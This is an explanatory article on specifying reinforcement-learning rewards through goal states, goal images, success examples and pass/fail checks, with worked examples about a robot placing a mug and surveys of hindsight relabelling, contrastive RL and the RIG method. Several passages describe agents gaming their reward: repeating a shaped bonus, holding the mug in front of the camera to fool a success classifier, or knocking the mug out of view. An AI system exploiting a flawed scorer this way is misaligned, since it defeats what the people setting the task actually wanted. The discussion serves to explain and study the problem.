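# Specifying Reward by Goal States and Examples of Success

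## What it means to specify a task by its result

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. *Reinforcement Learning: A Survey* (Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, 1996) describes an agent that must learn how to behave by acting in a changing environment. The designer supplies a number, the reward, instead of telling the agent which action is right, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour to make the reward high.

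Someone therefore has to turn what they want into that number, and one family of methods does this by specifying the result. The user either shows the system what the world looks like once the task is complete or inspects the finished work and marks it as a pass or a fail. The system has to find the steps in between. Researchers use these methods for robots, language models that answer questions, and agents that operate software.

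A robot arm that has to put a mug on a coaster is a simple, real example. In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) trained an arm to push mugs onto a coaster using camera images. Their tasks took one to four hours of practice on the physical robot.

### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

The *state* is the full condition of the world at one moment, including where the mug and the coaster are, whether the mug is upright, and the angles of the arm's joints. The robot rarely has access to all of this. It receives an *observation*, in this case a camera image, and one observation can fit several states. *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview* (Murphy, 2024) gives the example of a picture of a door, which could come from many places. A picture of the mug taken from table height is ambiguous in the same way, since the mug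 may be on the coaster or a few centimetres behind it.

An *action* is one small movement of the gripper. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that the agent uses to choose its next action from what it observes. After each action, the environment moves to a new state and the agent receives a reward, a single number. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines a *trajectory* as the resulting sequence of states and actions.

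The algorithm tries to maximise the sum of the rewards over the whole attempt, the *return*. Most methods shrink later rewards by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount keeps the sum finite when an attempt has no fixed end, and it favours reaching the goal sooner. In Murphy's figures, with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17.

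The *value function* gives the return the agent can expect from a state if it keeps to its policy. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 when the mug lands on the coaster, which ends the attempt, and 0 at every other moment, with γ = 0.9. If each step reliably succeeds, a state where the gripper holds the mug one step away from the coaster has a reward of 0 but a value of 0.9. Two steps away the value is 0.81, and three steps away it is 0.73. Each of these values is the current reward plus γ times the value of the next state. This relation is the Bellman equation, and many algorithms use it to spread a distant reward back to the states that lead to it.

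This machinery is the same for a mug, a door or a game of chess, and only the reward is particular to the task. Two algorithms can learn different things from the same reward, so *MLREF* (2026), a paper on using language models to design rewards, slightly overstates the reward's role when it concludes that the choice of reward entirely determines the learned behaviour. Its formal set-up usefully separates the reward R, which the algorithm optimises, from a fitness function F, which measures how well the resulting policy performs the task. For the mug, one can think of F as the kitchen owner's verdict after watching the trained robot for a week. The owner cannot install F in the robot and has to provide some R instead.

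### Why the result is easier to show than to program

In a simulator, the reward for the mug takes one line of code. The program reads the coordinates of the mug and coaster and returns 1 if the mug is upright and the two centres are within, say, two centimetres of each other. On a real table, the robot has a camera image instead of those coordinates. Even a colour image of only 100 by 100 pixels contains 30,000 numbers, and none of them is the position of the mug. *An Extensible Interactive Interface for Agent Design* (Rahtz, Fang and colleagues, 2019) cites rewards on high-dimensional observations of this kind as an example of a task that is hard to specify directly.

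Engineers can get around the difficulty with extra equipment. Singh and colleagues list thermal cameras for tracking liquids, motion capture for tracking objects and an accelerometer for detecting the state of a door, and they point out that every new task needs its own installation. Engineers can instead hand-build a vision system that finds the mug in the picture, but learning from raw images is attractive because nobody has to build such a system.

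A correct reward can still be hard to learn from. An untrained arm almost never puts a mug on a coaster by accident, so nearly every attempt scores 0 and gives the algorithm little information. This problem is called *sparse reward*, and designers often respond with *shaping*, an extra reward for apparent progress. Shaping can backfire. Murphy describes how a football-playing agent with a bonus for touching the ball may learn to touch it repeatedly rather than try to win, and a mug robot with a bonus for touching the mug could do the same. One remedy restricts the bonus to the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is a score for each state and s′ is the state that follows s. Over a whole attempt the intermediate terms cancel, so the robot loses about as much by letting go of the mug as it gained by touching it, and the bonus gives it no reason to repeat the touch. Somebody still has to write Φ, however,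 and with camera input that is hard for the same reason that writing the reward is.

Robot researchers in 2026 often settle for a reward that depends only on whether the task is complete, which still requires some way to detect completion. *VaDar* (2026) bases its reward on a binary success flag, on the grounds that a dense measure of progress is hard to define for manipulation. In *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt Using Minimal Data?* (2026), the reward is 0 if the robot completes the task within the time limit and −1 otherwise.

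One could instead give the robot a *demonstration*, a full record of someone doing the task, actions included. With a robot arm, a person often provides this by guiding the arm through the motion by hand or steering it by remote control. Singh and colleagues consider demonstrations burdensome and unintuitive for users to provide. They also object on principle, because a demonstration shows how to do the task, which reinforcement learning ought to discover.

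A *success example* is a state or image in which the task is already complete, without the actions that led to it. To make one for the mug, a person puts the mug on the coaster by hand and takes a picture. *MURAL* (2021) argues that successful outcomes are often easier to provide than full demonstrations or a hand-designed shaped reward. The user doesn't have to be able to do the task the way the robot does. Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov (2021) observe in *Replacing Rewards with Examples* that a person with two arms can produce success examples for a robot with one, or can search for them on the internet.

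### Four forms of the result

A *goal state* is one state of the world that the system must bring about. For the mug, it is a list of numbers that place the mug upright at given coordinates with its handle pointing east. If the list covers the whole state, it also specifies the angle at which the arm is folded back. A simple reward is 1 when the current state matches the list to within some tolerance. The relevant quantities must be measurable, so this approach is more practical in simulators and instrumented laboratories than in kitchens.

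A *goal image* is a photograph or rendered picture of how the world should look when the task is complete. The user photographs the mug on the coaster through the robot's camera, and the reward rises as the current view comes to resemble the photograph. *GIFT* (2026) instead uses an image-editing model to generate the goal image from the written instruction and the robot's first view of the scene. In their survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that visual goals capture physical detail that is hard to put into words, but warn that they are sensitive to the viewpoint, the look of the objects and the layout of the scene.

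With a *set of success examples*, the user supplies, for instance, thirty pictures of the mug on the coaster, in different positions, with the handle at different angles, in morning light and lamplight. The designer commonly trains a success classifier on them, a model that outputs the probability that a state is a success, and uses its output as the reward. Eysenbach and colleagues note that with a single success state the problem is the same as reaching a given goal. A larger set adds the information that the task has many acceptable solutions.

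The last form is a *pass-or-fail verdict on a finished result*. After the robot's attempt, a person, a pressure sensor under the coaster, or a model that looks at the final camera frame returns 1 or 0. The user supplies no picture of success. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) includes a prompt for a model that judges whether a simulated robot has pushed a mug under a coffee machine. The model outputs 1 only if the mug is fully under the machine and a small green dot marking correct placement is visible.

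This kind of verdict also works for tasks with no physical scene to photograph. *A Survey on Complex Tasks for Goal-Directed Interactive Agents* (Hartmann and Koller, 2024) distinguishes tasks that require the agent to reach one of a set of goal states from tasks that require it to submit a correct answer to a question. For an answer or a piece of code, the verdict comes from a *checker*, a program or model that accepts or rejects the finished product.

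### The gap about ends

Suppose the thirty photographs all show an empty blue mug standing upright, well inside the rim of the coaster. The robot might instead leave a quarter of the mug's base hanging over the rim, set the mug upside down, or push the coaster to the edge of the table and place the mug on it there. The gap about ends is that the photographs do not determine whether these or any other states also count as success, because many different rules for classifying those states are consistent with all thirty examples.

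More photographs, including photographs of failures, narrow the gap, but each one settles only the case it shows and whatever the learning system infers from it. A single goal state tends to err in the other direction, by being too strict. Read literally, it excludes a mug whose handle points west, though almost no user would mind.

Eysenbach and colleagues give the difficulty an exact form for states that solve the task only some of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a state s solves the task is

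p(success | s) = p(s | success) × p(success) / p(s)

where p(s) is how often the user visited the state, successfully or not. The success examples reveal only the first factor on the right. Take a user who hands over 100 success examples, 80 with the mug placed at the centre of the coaster and 20 with it placed near the rim, where it sometimes tips off. If the user had tried the centre 80 times and the rim 80 times, the centre works always and the rim one time in four. If the user had tried the centre 800 times and the rim 20 times, the centre works one time in ten and the rim always. The 100 examples are the same in both cases. A method that learns from success examples therefore has to assume something about the attempts that it never saw.

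People who want a definite standard of success have to specify it. *RoboReward* (2026), which covers vision-language reward models for robots, uses a five-point scale, and its instructions separate the core of a task from details that may be minor. If the object is in the right place but its original cloth is no longer under it, the outcome should get a 4 rather than a 3. Small deviations in placement and whether the gripper lets go at the end can also be minor. For a mug of hot coffee, another user might well consider letting go essential. A photograph of the mug on a coaster would not show whether the person who took it held that view.

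### The gap about means

Now suppose everyone agrees on which final states are successes. One policy lifts the mug, carries it around the person sitting at the table and sets it down after 17 steps. Another swings it past the person's face and sets it down after 15. The mug, coaster, arm and person end up in exactly the same positions. An *outcome-only reward* depends only on the final result, so it is 1 for both. The gap about means is that two executions with the same final state always get the same reward.

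Discounting makes the problem slightly worse. With γ = 0.99, the swing past the face has a return of 0.86 and the careful detour has a return of 0.84, so training favours the swing. More examples of success cannot help, because both executions end in the same photograph.

A designer can deliberately leave the way a result was achieved out of the reward. The coffee-machine prompt in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* includes the instruction "Ignore the robot's arm position or motion." The instruction makes sense for judging whether the mug is in place, but when that judgment is used as a training signal, it also leaves out everything the arm did to get the mug there.

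Zhang and colleagues describe how the same property affects learning. A terminal success signal, they write, provides little information about the execution and cannot distinguish an action that advanced the task from one that undid earlier progress. The progress rewards they survey supply some of the missing information by scoring the attempt as it unfolds, but they can still score the swing past the face highly because it moves toward the coaster. A demonstration conveys the intended procedure as well as the final state, but it requires work from the user and somewhat limits the robot's freedom to find a better way.

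Two similar cases are easy to confuse with this one. The first is a side effect. If the arm knocks a glass to the floor, the final states do differ, but the reward reflects the difference only if someone thought to include the glass. In the second case, the history is part of what the user asked for. Murphy mentions the Minecraft instruction to shear a sheep for its wool, which is hard to verify from any single state. "Wipe the coaster, then put the mug on it" is also hard to verify from the final state, because the mug covers the coaster.

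### Scorer error

A third problem is that the success classifier can be wrong about the state. Suppose the user's wishes are clear, and the labelled pictures include plenty of mugs beside the coaster, marked as failures. The robot holds the mug in the air between the camera and the coaster, so that the mug appears to rest on the coaster in the image, and the classifier returns a success probability of 0.97. Anyone in the room would call this a failure. The classifier's mistake is a *false positive*, a failure that it scores as a success.

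Such mistakes matter more in training than in an ordinary image-sorting task, because the learning algorithm steers the policy toward whatever scores well. Singh and colleagues describe how a policy can reach states unlike those in the classifier's training data, where the classifier's output is unreliable, and collect the reward there. This shift during training toward outcomes that score well but are not what was wanted is called *exploitation*.

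Scorer error and the gap about ends can be hard to tell apart in practice, since a classifier has to return some number for the upside-down mug too, but they need different fixes. More labels or a second camera will correct the score for the mug in mid-air, because the right answer already exists, whereas somebody first has to decide the right answer for the upside-down mug. Neither fix addresses the gap about means.

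Experimenters can eliminate scorer error by training in a simulator with a *ground-truth reward*, which a program computes from the real task condition, here the actual coordinates of the mug and coaster. Holding the mug up to the camera then earns nothing, but swinging it past the person's face on the way to the coaster still earns 1.

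## Learning to reach any given state

Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning trains one policy that takes both the current state and the goal as inputs, so the user can change the task by changing the goal. If a robot had to learn each goal state separately, moving the coaster to the other side of the table would require a new training run.

The formulation goes back to Leslie Kaelbling's 1993 paper *Learning to Achieve Goals*. In 2015 Schaul and colleagues combined it with function approximation and called the result universal value function approximators. Their function Q(s, a, g) estimates the return from taking action a in state s and then continuing to pursue goal g. Each goal has its own reward function, and the goal stays fixed for the whole attempt. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) summarises the main result, which is that a network can learn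 Q(s, a, g) from the ordinary Bellman equation, and the policy that picks the action with the highest Q can handle combinations of state and action that were not in its training. Reaching two nearby points on a table takes similar arm movements, so practice on one goal should help with nearby goals.

### Why the reward almost never fires at first

The most literal reward is 1 when the state equals the goal and 0 otherwise. Ding, Phielipp and colleagues (2019), in *Goal-conditioned Imitation Learning*, note that a robot would in practice never collect it, because its sensors almost never return exactly the same readings twice. Designers therefore allow a tolerance ε. In the version that Andrychowicz and colleagues use,

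r = 0 if the distance between the new state and g is at most ε, and r = −1 otherwise.

Even with a tolerance, success is rare. Suppose the goal fixes ten coordinates and the tolerance accepts one twentieth of each coordinate's range. The goal region then fills 1/20¹⁰ of the space, about one part in ten trillion. This is only a rough guide, because random movements don't spread evenly over the space, but experiments also show that success is rare. In *A Single Goal is All You Need*, Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024) ran a random policy on three simulated tasks in which a robot arm puts a block in a bin, a lid on a box or a peg in a hole. The policy never succeeded in 600,000 attempts (75 million steps) at each task.

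When every reward is −1 and γ = 0.9, the Q values of all actions approach −10, so they give the policy no basis for choosing between actions. A larger ε would make success more common, but it would also change the task. For example, with ε at 15 centimetres, a mug standing next to the coaster would count as a success.

### Hindsight experience replay

Andrychowicz and colleagues start from the observation that a failed attempt at one goal is a successful attempt at another. For example, a robot has to push a mug across a table from (10, 10) to within 2 centimetres of (30, 20), with coordinates in centimetres. After four steps the mug is at (20, 11), about 13 centimetres short.

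| Step | Mug after the step | Reward for goal (30, 20) | Reward for goal (20, 11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (10, 10) | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | (13, 10) | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | (17, 11) | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | (20, 11) | −1 | 0 |

The algorithm first stores the four steps in a memory called the replay buffer, with the original goal and four rewards of −1. It then stores the same steps again with (20, 11) as the goal and recomputes the rewards, which gives the last column. The actions and the mug's positions stay the same. This is valid because the goal affects which actions the robot chooses but not how a mug slides when pushed. The learning algorithm must be *off-policy*, meaning that it can learn from actions chosen by a different policy or by the same policy with a different goal.

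The algorithm then applies the Bellman equation to the relabelled copy. If the mug can stay where it is, the fourth action has a value of 0 for the goal (20, 11). The third action has a value of −1 + 0.9 × 0 = −1, the second −1.9 and the first −2.71, as long as the robot has found no faster route. All four are well above −10, so the network can now learn about pushing a mug to (20, 11). Because the goal is an input to the network, part of what it learns carries over to other goals. As the robot improves, it pushes mugs further, so the relabelled goals are further away too, and (30, 20) eventually falls within the range it has practised. Andrychowicz and colleagues call this an implicit curriculum.

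Their first experiment used a string of n bits. Each action flips one bit, and the reward is −1 until the string matches a random target. A standard deep Q-network solved the task only up to n = 13 (8,192 possible strings). With relabelling, the same algorithm solved it up to n = 50 (about 10¹⁵ strings). They acknowledge that a shaped reward that counts the wrong bits would also have solved this toy problem, but such a count has no easy equivalent in harder tasks.

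They then trained a simulated seven-jointed Fetch robot arm on three tasks: pushing a box across a table, hitting a puck so that it slides to a point beyond the arm's reach, and lifting a box to a point in the air. Comparisons showed that relabelling was crucial to learning these tasks, and that it worked better with the sparse reward than with shaped ones. To help with the lifting task, they started half of the training attempts with the box in the robot's grip, but they later found that placing some of the goals on the table was enough. The policies also worked on a physical robot without further training.

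The simplest version uses the final state of the attempt as the new goal. Other versions draw the goal from any later state in the same attempt, from the whole attempt, or from everything the robot has encountered so far. *ACDER* (2020), which builds on the method, reports that drawing from later states in the same attempt worked best, with four or eight relabelled copies for every original.

Relabelling is slow to get past bottlenecks because it expands outward from what the robot can already do. Ding and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to grasp an object before it can reach any state in which the object is somewhere else, and they use 20 demonstrations to speed up learning. *Autonomous Learning from Success and Failure* (Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues, 2025) criticises a simplified descendant of the method that just imitates the relabelled attempts. It discards the fact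 that the robot failed to reach its original goal, so bad initial habits can reinforce themselves. Learning from that failure requires estimating how far the outcome was from the original goal, and writing the distance measure by hand brings back the reward engineering that relabelling was supposed to remove. Zhang and colleagues instead train a network to estimate whether two states lie close together in time in the robot's own experience.

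### Time spent at the goal

Contrastive reinforcement learning, which Eysenbach and colleagues introduced in 2022, does without a tolerance in training. It starts from a quantity called the *discounted occupancy* of the goal:

occupancy of g = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ p(sₜ = g), for t = 0, 1, 2, …

Here p(sₜ = g) is the probability that the system is in state g after t steps. If the system stops at each step with probability 1 − γ, the occupancy is the probability that it stops at the goal g.

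The occupancy equals the value function for a goal-reaching reward, up to a constant factor. Suppose the reward is 1 whenever the system is at g and 0 otherwise. The expected reward at step t is then p(sₜ = g), and the expected return is Σ γᵗ p(sₜ = g), which is the occupancy divided by 1 − γ, as Korniak, Dybek and colleagues (2026) write out in *Three Steps at a Time*. Because the factor is constant, a policy that maximises the occupancy also maximises the value. For continuous states, the probabilities become probability densities, and the reward becomes the density of landing on g at the next step.

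The formula contains a decision that a user who supplies a goal state may not notice. Take γ = 0.9 and two policies whose results are certain. The first brings the mug to the goal at step 5 and leaves it there. Its occupancy is

0.1 × (0.9⁵ + 0.9⁶ + 0.9⁷ + …) = 0.9⁵ = 0.59.

The second policy gets the mug to the goal sooner, at step 3, but the mug slides past and never returns, so the occupancy is 0.1 × 0.9³ = 0.07. The slower policy scores eight times as much because its mug stays at the goal.

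If the attempt ended at the first contact with the goal, with a reward of 1, the order would be reversed even though the goal state is the same. The sliding mug would score 0.9³ = 0.73 and the resting mug 0.59. Rewarding occupancy is sensible for a mug on a coaster, but for a robot that has to press a doorbell it would favour leaning on the button. The user has to know which rule the training uses, because the list of numbers doesn't specify whether the state is supposed to last.

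### Two encoders and a matching task

Contrastive reinforcement learning estimates the occupancy from recorded attempts, because computing it directly would require knowing where each action leads in the long run. It trains two encoder networks on a matching task. One turns a state and action into a vector φ(s, a), and the other turns a goal into a vector ψ(g). The score f(s, a, g) measures how well the two vectors match. Liu and colleagues use the dot product φ(s, a)·ψ(g), while other versions use the negative of the distance between the vectors.

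For each training example, the algorithm draws a state and action from the buffer and then a state that came later in the same attempt. It chooses the gap at random so that a gap one step longer is γ times as likely. With γ = 0.9, the average gap is about ten steps. This later state is the positive example g⁺. Future states that belong to other examples serve as negatives. The loss, called InfoNCE, is

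loss = −log [ exp f(s, a, g⁺) / Σⱼ exp f(s, a, gⱼ) ]

where the sum runs over the positive and all the negatives. If the positive scores 2 and two negatives score 0 and −1, the fraction is 7.39 / (7.39 + 1 + 0.37) = 0.84 and the loss is 0.17. Raising the first score or lowering the others reduces the loss.

With enough data and a flexible enough network, exp f(s, a, g) becomes proportional to p(g | s, a) / p(g). The numerator is the occupancy of g after taking action a in state s, and the denominator is how common g is among all future states. Suppose the state with the mug on the coaster makes up 2% of all sampled future states, 6% of those that follow a gentle push and 1% of those that follow a hard one. The ratios are 3 and 0.5. Both ratios have the same denominator, so the score ranks the two pushes as the occupancy does. A policy network then learns to choose actions with a high score.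 The estimate describes the policies that collected the data, so the algorithm has to alternate between collecting attempts, updating the encoders and improving the policy.

### One goal and no reward

In the original method, the user supplied a range of goals for practice, including easy ones. Liu and colleagues instead had their system pursue a single hard goal in every attempt, with no reward, demonstration or intermediate goal. The system still trains its policy network on relabelled goals from its own attempts, and it does worse without these relabelled goals.

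They had expected this to fail. Until the first success, the goal never appears among the future states in the data, so its score is a guess, and the system has no obvious mechanism for exploring. It nevertheless solved all three arm tasks and a spiral maze. Averaged over five runs, the first success came after 3,197 attempts for the box lid, 9,329 for the bin, 15,895 for the peg and 11,724 for the maze. It also had considerably higher success rates than a version that practised on goals of graded difficulty chosen by people.

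The arm first learned to move its gripper around, then to nudge the object, and then to pick it up. Along the way, it also did things with no clear connection to the goal, such as punching the lid so that it flipped over. In the bin task, one run produced a policy that pushes and flicks the block into place, and another run with the same goal state produced one that picks the block up gently. The difference would matter a great deal to a user with a fragile block.

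*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation of why the method explores. If the encoders have learned to match each state and action with the average vector of the states that follow, the policy maximises the discounted sum of ψ(s)·ψ(g) over the states it visits. The similarity between a state's vector and the goal's vector therefore acts as an internal reward. At the start of training, nearly every state's vector is similar to the goal's. A second theorem shows that, in a simplified setting where the goal's vector is fixed and the system has not found the goal, training pushes the similarity of visited states down to zero, so the system moves on to states it hasn't tried. After a success, the states on the successful route become more similar to the goal, and the system repeats the route.

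To test this without a neural network, Bastankhah and colleagues gave every state of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle its own vector in a table. Before the first success, a state's similarity to the goal fell as the system visited it more often, and after the first success it rose with more visits. When they replaced the vectors with a separate number for each state-goal pair, learning needed about 100 times as many samples. The exploration therefore depends on compressing the states into vectors, not on the matching loss alone.

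They also edited the vectors directly in a four-room maze. When they gave a patch of one room the same vector as the goal, the system was drawn to the patch and often detoured through it even when it reached the real goal. When they gave a whole room the opposite vector, the system avoided that room in both training and testing and found other routes. Editing the vectors can therefore restrict how the system reaches its goal, but an engineer has to do the editing, and a user who only supplies a goal state cannot express such a restriction. The evidence comes from small mazes and a puzzle, and they have not proved how many samples the method needs.

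### Deeper networks and harder benchmarks

Policies in this field usually have two to five layers. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) used up to 1,024 layers with contrastive reinforcement learning. In their ten main tasks, all simulated, four-legged "ants" and humanoids have to move to a position, sometimes through a maze, and arms have to move objects. They measure performance by how many of 1,000 steps the system spends near the goal.

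Networks of up to 64 layers did two to five times better than four-layer networks on the arm tasks, more than 20 times better in the long ant mazes and more than 50 times better on humanoid tasks. The largest ratios are partly due to how badly the small networks did, since a humanoid with a four-layer network falls over or throws itself towards the target. Performance tended to jump at particular depths. At 16 layers the humanoid walked upright to the goal. In a maze with a wall in the way, a 64-layer humanoid struggled and collapsed. A 256-layer one learned to vault over the wall or to sit on it and worm its way across, although the goal did not specify whether going over the wall was acceptable.

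Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) built *OGBench* to test whether a system can learn from a fixed set of recordings, without any practice of its own. It has 8 types of environment, 85 datasets and 6 reference algorithms. Korniak and colleagues used it to test a small change to contrastive reinforcement learning, in which the first encoder sees three consecutive actions instead of one. They report an average improvement of 31.7% on OGBench's object-handling tasks, and a 93.1% higher success rate on 11 movement and navigation tasks with live practice.

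Results varied widely around the average. On noisy recordings of a four-by-four button puzzle, success rose from 1% to 42%. On cleaner recordings of a robot arranging cubes, it rose from 74% to 81% for one cube but fell from 29% to 25% for two and from 12% to 5% for three. For four cubes, it was 0% before and after, and the other five methods in the comparison also scored 0%.

Live practice has produced better results with cubes. In *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration*, Park, Son and colleagues (2026) describe a system that learns to build towers of up to eight cubes, given only the current state and the goal state. Established exploration methods never succeeded on such a tower in a billion steps. The system finds waypoints by interpolating between the vectors of the current state and the goal, and it adjusts their number as the tower grows. Versions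 with a fixed number made little progress on the eight-cube tower. The tallest tower they report with a gripper has five cubes; in the benchmark's other tasks, the system applies forces directly to the cubes. All the experiments ran in simulation with exact state measurements, and the training required so much practice that it would be expensive on a real robot.

Success rates from different papers can also measure different things. In the single-task versions of OGBench, as *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) describes them, an attempt ends when the system reaches the goal, so the success rate doesn't measure whether the system can stay there. *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Swaminathan, Gondha and colleagues, 2026) reports both whether the system ever entered the goal region and how many steps it spent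 there. When an arm had to push a cylinder, one variant of the method entered the region in 69% of attempts and another in 48%. But after first arriving, the first variant spent 39% of the remaining steps inside the region, compared with 66% for the second.

They attribute the difference to practice, since the second variant pursues each waypoint for 25 steps and its recordings therefore include many stretches where it reaches a target and stays there. Training a policy with an objective that favours staying doesn't guarantee that it will stay. A benchmark that counts only the first arrival would have ranked the two variants in the opposite order.

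### Who decides which coordinates matter

In most of these experiments, a goal specifies only part of a state. The simulator used by Andrychowicz and colleagues tracks the angle and speed of every joint and the position, rotation and speed of every object, but their goal is just three numbers giving the position of the box or puck. They supply a function that extracts this position from any state, and they compute the reward by comparing it with the goal. Swaminathan and colleagues likewise assume a "known projection" from states to goals, which extracts the robot's position in navigation tasks and the object's position in pushing tasks.

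The designer settles the gap about ends by hand when choosing which parts of the state the projection keeps. If it keeps the full state, a mug whose handle points a different way than in the goal state counts as a failure. If it keeps only the position, an upside-down mug counts as a success as long as its centre is in the right place. Keeping the position and the tilt gets both cases right, but only because somebody thought about handles and upside-down mugs beforehand. In the pushing task of Andrychowicz and colleagues, the robot learned to move a box by a mixture of pushing and rolling. This counted as a complete success because the goal left out the box's orientation, but rolling a cup of coffee would spill it.

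Ding and colleagues define the goal differently from task to task. When a simulated arm places a block, the goal is the block's position. When a moving point pushes a block, the goal has four numbers, two for where the block should end up and two for where the point should stop. Both definitions are reasonable, but a designer could not determine which to use just by looking at a finished scene. The success rates in these papers therefore measure how well a system reaches a goal that a designer has already defined.

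The available coordinates also limit which tasks a goal can describe. In *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference*, Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach (2026) argue that a single goal state can summarise many useful tasks, but acknowledge that their method is limited by the state space they define. Related work has shown how to turn any reward-based task into a goal-reaching one by adding to the state, though Wantlin et al. note that these additions may be hard to design. For example, "wipe the coaster, then put the mug on it" can be written as a goal state only if the state records whether the coaster was wiped.

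A projection also requires the mug's position to be one of the numbers in the state, so a user who provides a photograph as the goal has no such coordinate to select.

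## A photograph as the goal, in the RIG robot experiments

The simplest way to compare a goal photograph with the robot's current camera image is to subtract one from the other pixel by pixel, square the differences and add them up.

### Why pixel distance fails

Suppose a grey picture has 64 by 64 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. The mug covers 60 of the 4,096 pixels, and its brightness differs from the table's by 0.5. (To keep the sums short, the coaster is the same grey as the table.) If the robot leaves the mug in the wrong place, the picture is wrong at the 60 pixels where the mug should be and at the 60 where it is, which gives a squared distance of 120 × 0.5² = 30. If the robot puts the mug exactly where the photograph shows it, but a cloud makes the whole picture 0.1 dimmer, the squared distance is 4,096 × 0.1² ≈ 41, so the success is measured as farther from the goal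 than the failure.

Even in steady light, pixel distance is a poor measure of how close the mug is to its goal. Unless the mug overlaps its place in the photograph, the pixel distance is 30 whether the mug is 10 centimetres away or 50. If the robot knocks the mug out of the picture, only the 60 pixels where the mug should be differ from the photograph, and the pixel distance falls to 15. A policy that can't yet place the mug precisely would therefore get more reward by knocking it out of view.

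In *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals*, Nair, Pong and colleagues (2018) reject pixel distance because similar arrangements of the world can look extremely different. Their method, RIG (reinforcement learning with imagined goals), compresses the goal photograph and the current camera image into short codes and measures the distance between the codes. The robot learns the compression from its own camera images, without labels.

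### From a picture to a reward

The robot first moves at random while its camera records images. RIG then trains a *variational autoencoder* on them, which consists of two networks. The encoder turns an image into a short list of numbers, the *latent code* z, and the decoder redraws the image from the code. For each number, the encoder outputs a mean and a variance, and training maximises

E[log p(s | z)] − β × KL(q(z | s) ‖ p(z))

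The left-hand term is high when the decoder reproduces the image s accurately. The right-hand term is a penalty that grows as the encoder's distribution q differs more from the *prior* p, a bell curve centred on zero. KL is a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, and β (5 in these experiments) sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty limits how much detail the code can carry. It also packs the codes together, so a random draw from the prior usually decodes to a plausible picture.

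The reward is the negative distance between two codes. If e(s) is the mean code for the current image and e(g) the one for the goal image,

r = −‖e(s) − e(g)‖

Suppose the code had only two numbers, with the goal at (1.0, 0.5) and the current image at (0.4, −0.3). The distance is 1.0 and the reward is −1.0. A push that moves the code to (0.7, 0.1) halves the distance and raises the reward to −0.5, so the robot learns something even from a push that falls short of the goal. In a real code, the numbers needn't correspond to anything a person could name.

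Nair and colleagues also considered a weighted distance that divides each squared difference by the encoder's variance for that number. The justification is that minimising this distance maximises the probability of the goal's code given the current image, but the plain distance worked better. They suspect that very small variances made some rewards extremely large. For example, a difference of 0.1 adds 1 to the squared weighted distance when the variance is 0.01, but 100 when the variance is 0.0001.

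To practise, the robot draws a code at random and tries to reach it. These codes are the imagined goals of the title, and nobody has to photograph them. RIG draws them from a bell curve fitted to the codes of real images, because those codes don't follow the prior exactly.

RIG also relabels recorded steps with new goals, as hindsight experience replay does. Half of the goals used for learning are states the robot reached later in the same attempt, and the other half are sampled from the prior. The sampled goals are useful because RIG computes reward from distance, which gives a graded reward for any goal.

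As the policy improves, the camera records scenes that were missing from the random data, and the encoder may give them arbitrary codes. RIG therefore keeps training the autoencoder on new images during practice. After training, the user supplies a photograph, the encoder turns it into a code, and the policy pursues that code as it pursued the imagined ones.

### What the robots achieved

In simulation, a Sawyer robot arm had five separate tasks: reaching a position, pushing one puck, pushing two pucks, opening a door, and picking up and placing a ball. Nair and colleagues trained the autoencoder on 100 images for reaching and 10,000 for each of the other tasks. They scored each policy by how far the objects and the arm ended up from their true goal positions, so the arm's pose in the photograph counted as part of the goal.

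The experiments compared RIG with two earlier autoencoder methods, with hindsight experience replay using pixel distance, and with an "oracle" whose observations and rewards used the true positions. The earlier autoencoder methods had no way to choose practice goals, so they were given real goal images from the test distribution, an advantage over RIG.

RIG beat all the other image-based methods, and on the hardest tasks only RIG and the oracle found workable solutions. With two pucks RIG also beat the oracle, probably because the reward based on true positions had local optima where learning got stuck. In separate tests on the pushing task, learning was faster with code distance than with pixel distance, and the half-and-half mix of relabelled goals beat either kind alone by a large margin. A policy trained with two pucks still worked when the scene contained one puck or none, whereas a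 fixed list of coordinates would have needed a new format.

On a physical Sawyer arm, reaching took about 10,000 steps, or an hour of practice, and nearly matched the oracle. Pushing a puck took about 25,000 steps. Nair and colleagues then measured 15 test attempts by hand. The puck ended an average of 4.5 centimetres from its goal with RIG and 14.9 centimetres with pixel distance and hindsight relabelling. RIG is clearly better, but if a mug with an eight-centimetre base stopped 4.5 centimetres from the centre of a ten-centimetre coaster, about half its base would be over the edge.

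### Goals that fit the scene

RIG assumes that the robot can reach any picture the autoencoder can produce. This holds for one puck on one table. But if the puck is sometimes red and sometimes blue, the robot may spend an attempt trying to match a picture of a red puck when only the blue one is there. *Contextual Imagined Goals for Self-Supervised Robotic Learning* (Nair, Pong and colleagues, 2019) fixes this by splitting the code into two parts. One part, the context, comes from the first image of the attempt and can carry any amount of detail. The other describes the current image under a tight limit on detail, so training pushes everything that stays constant during an attempt into the context.

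The robot generates a goal by drawing a new value for the limited part and keeping the context, which yields the same puck on the same table in a new position. Because the current state and the goal share the context, it cancels when the algorithm computes the distance between them, and the puck's colour adds nothing to that distance. In a simulation with randomly coloured pucks, the original RIG never improved on its initial random policy, while the contextual version approached the oracle's performance.

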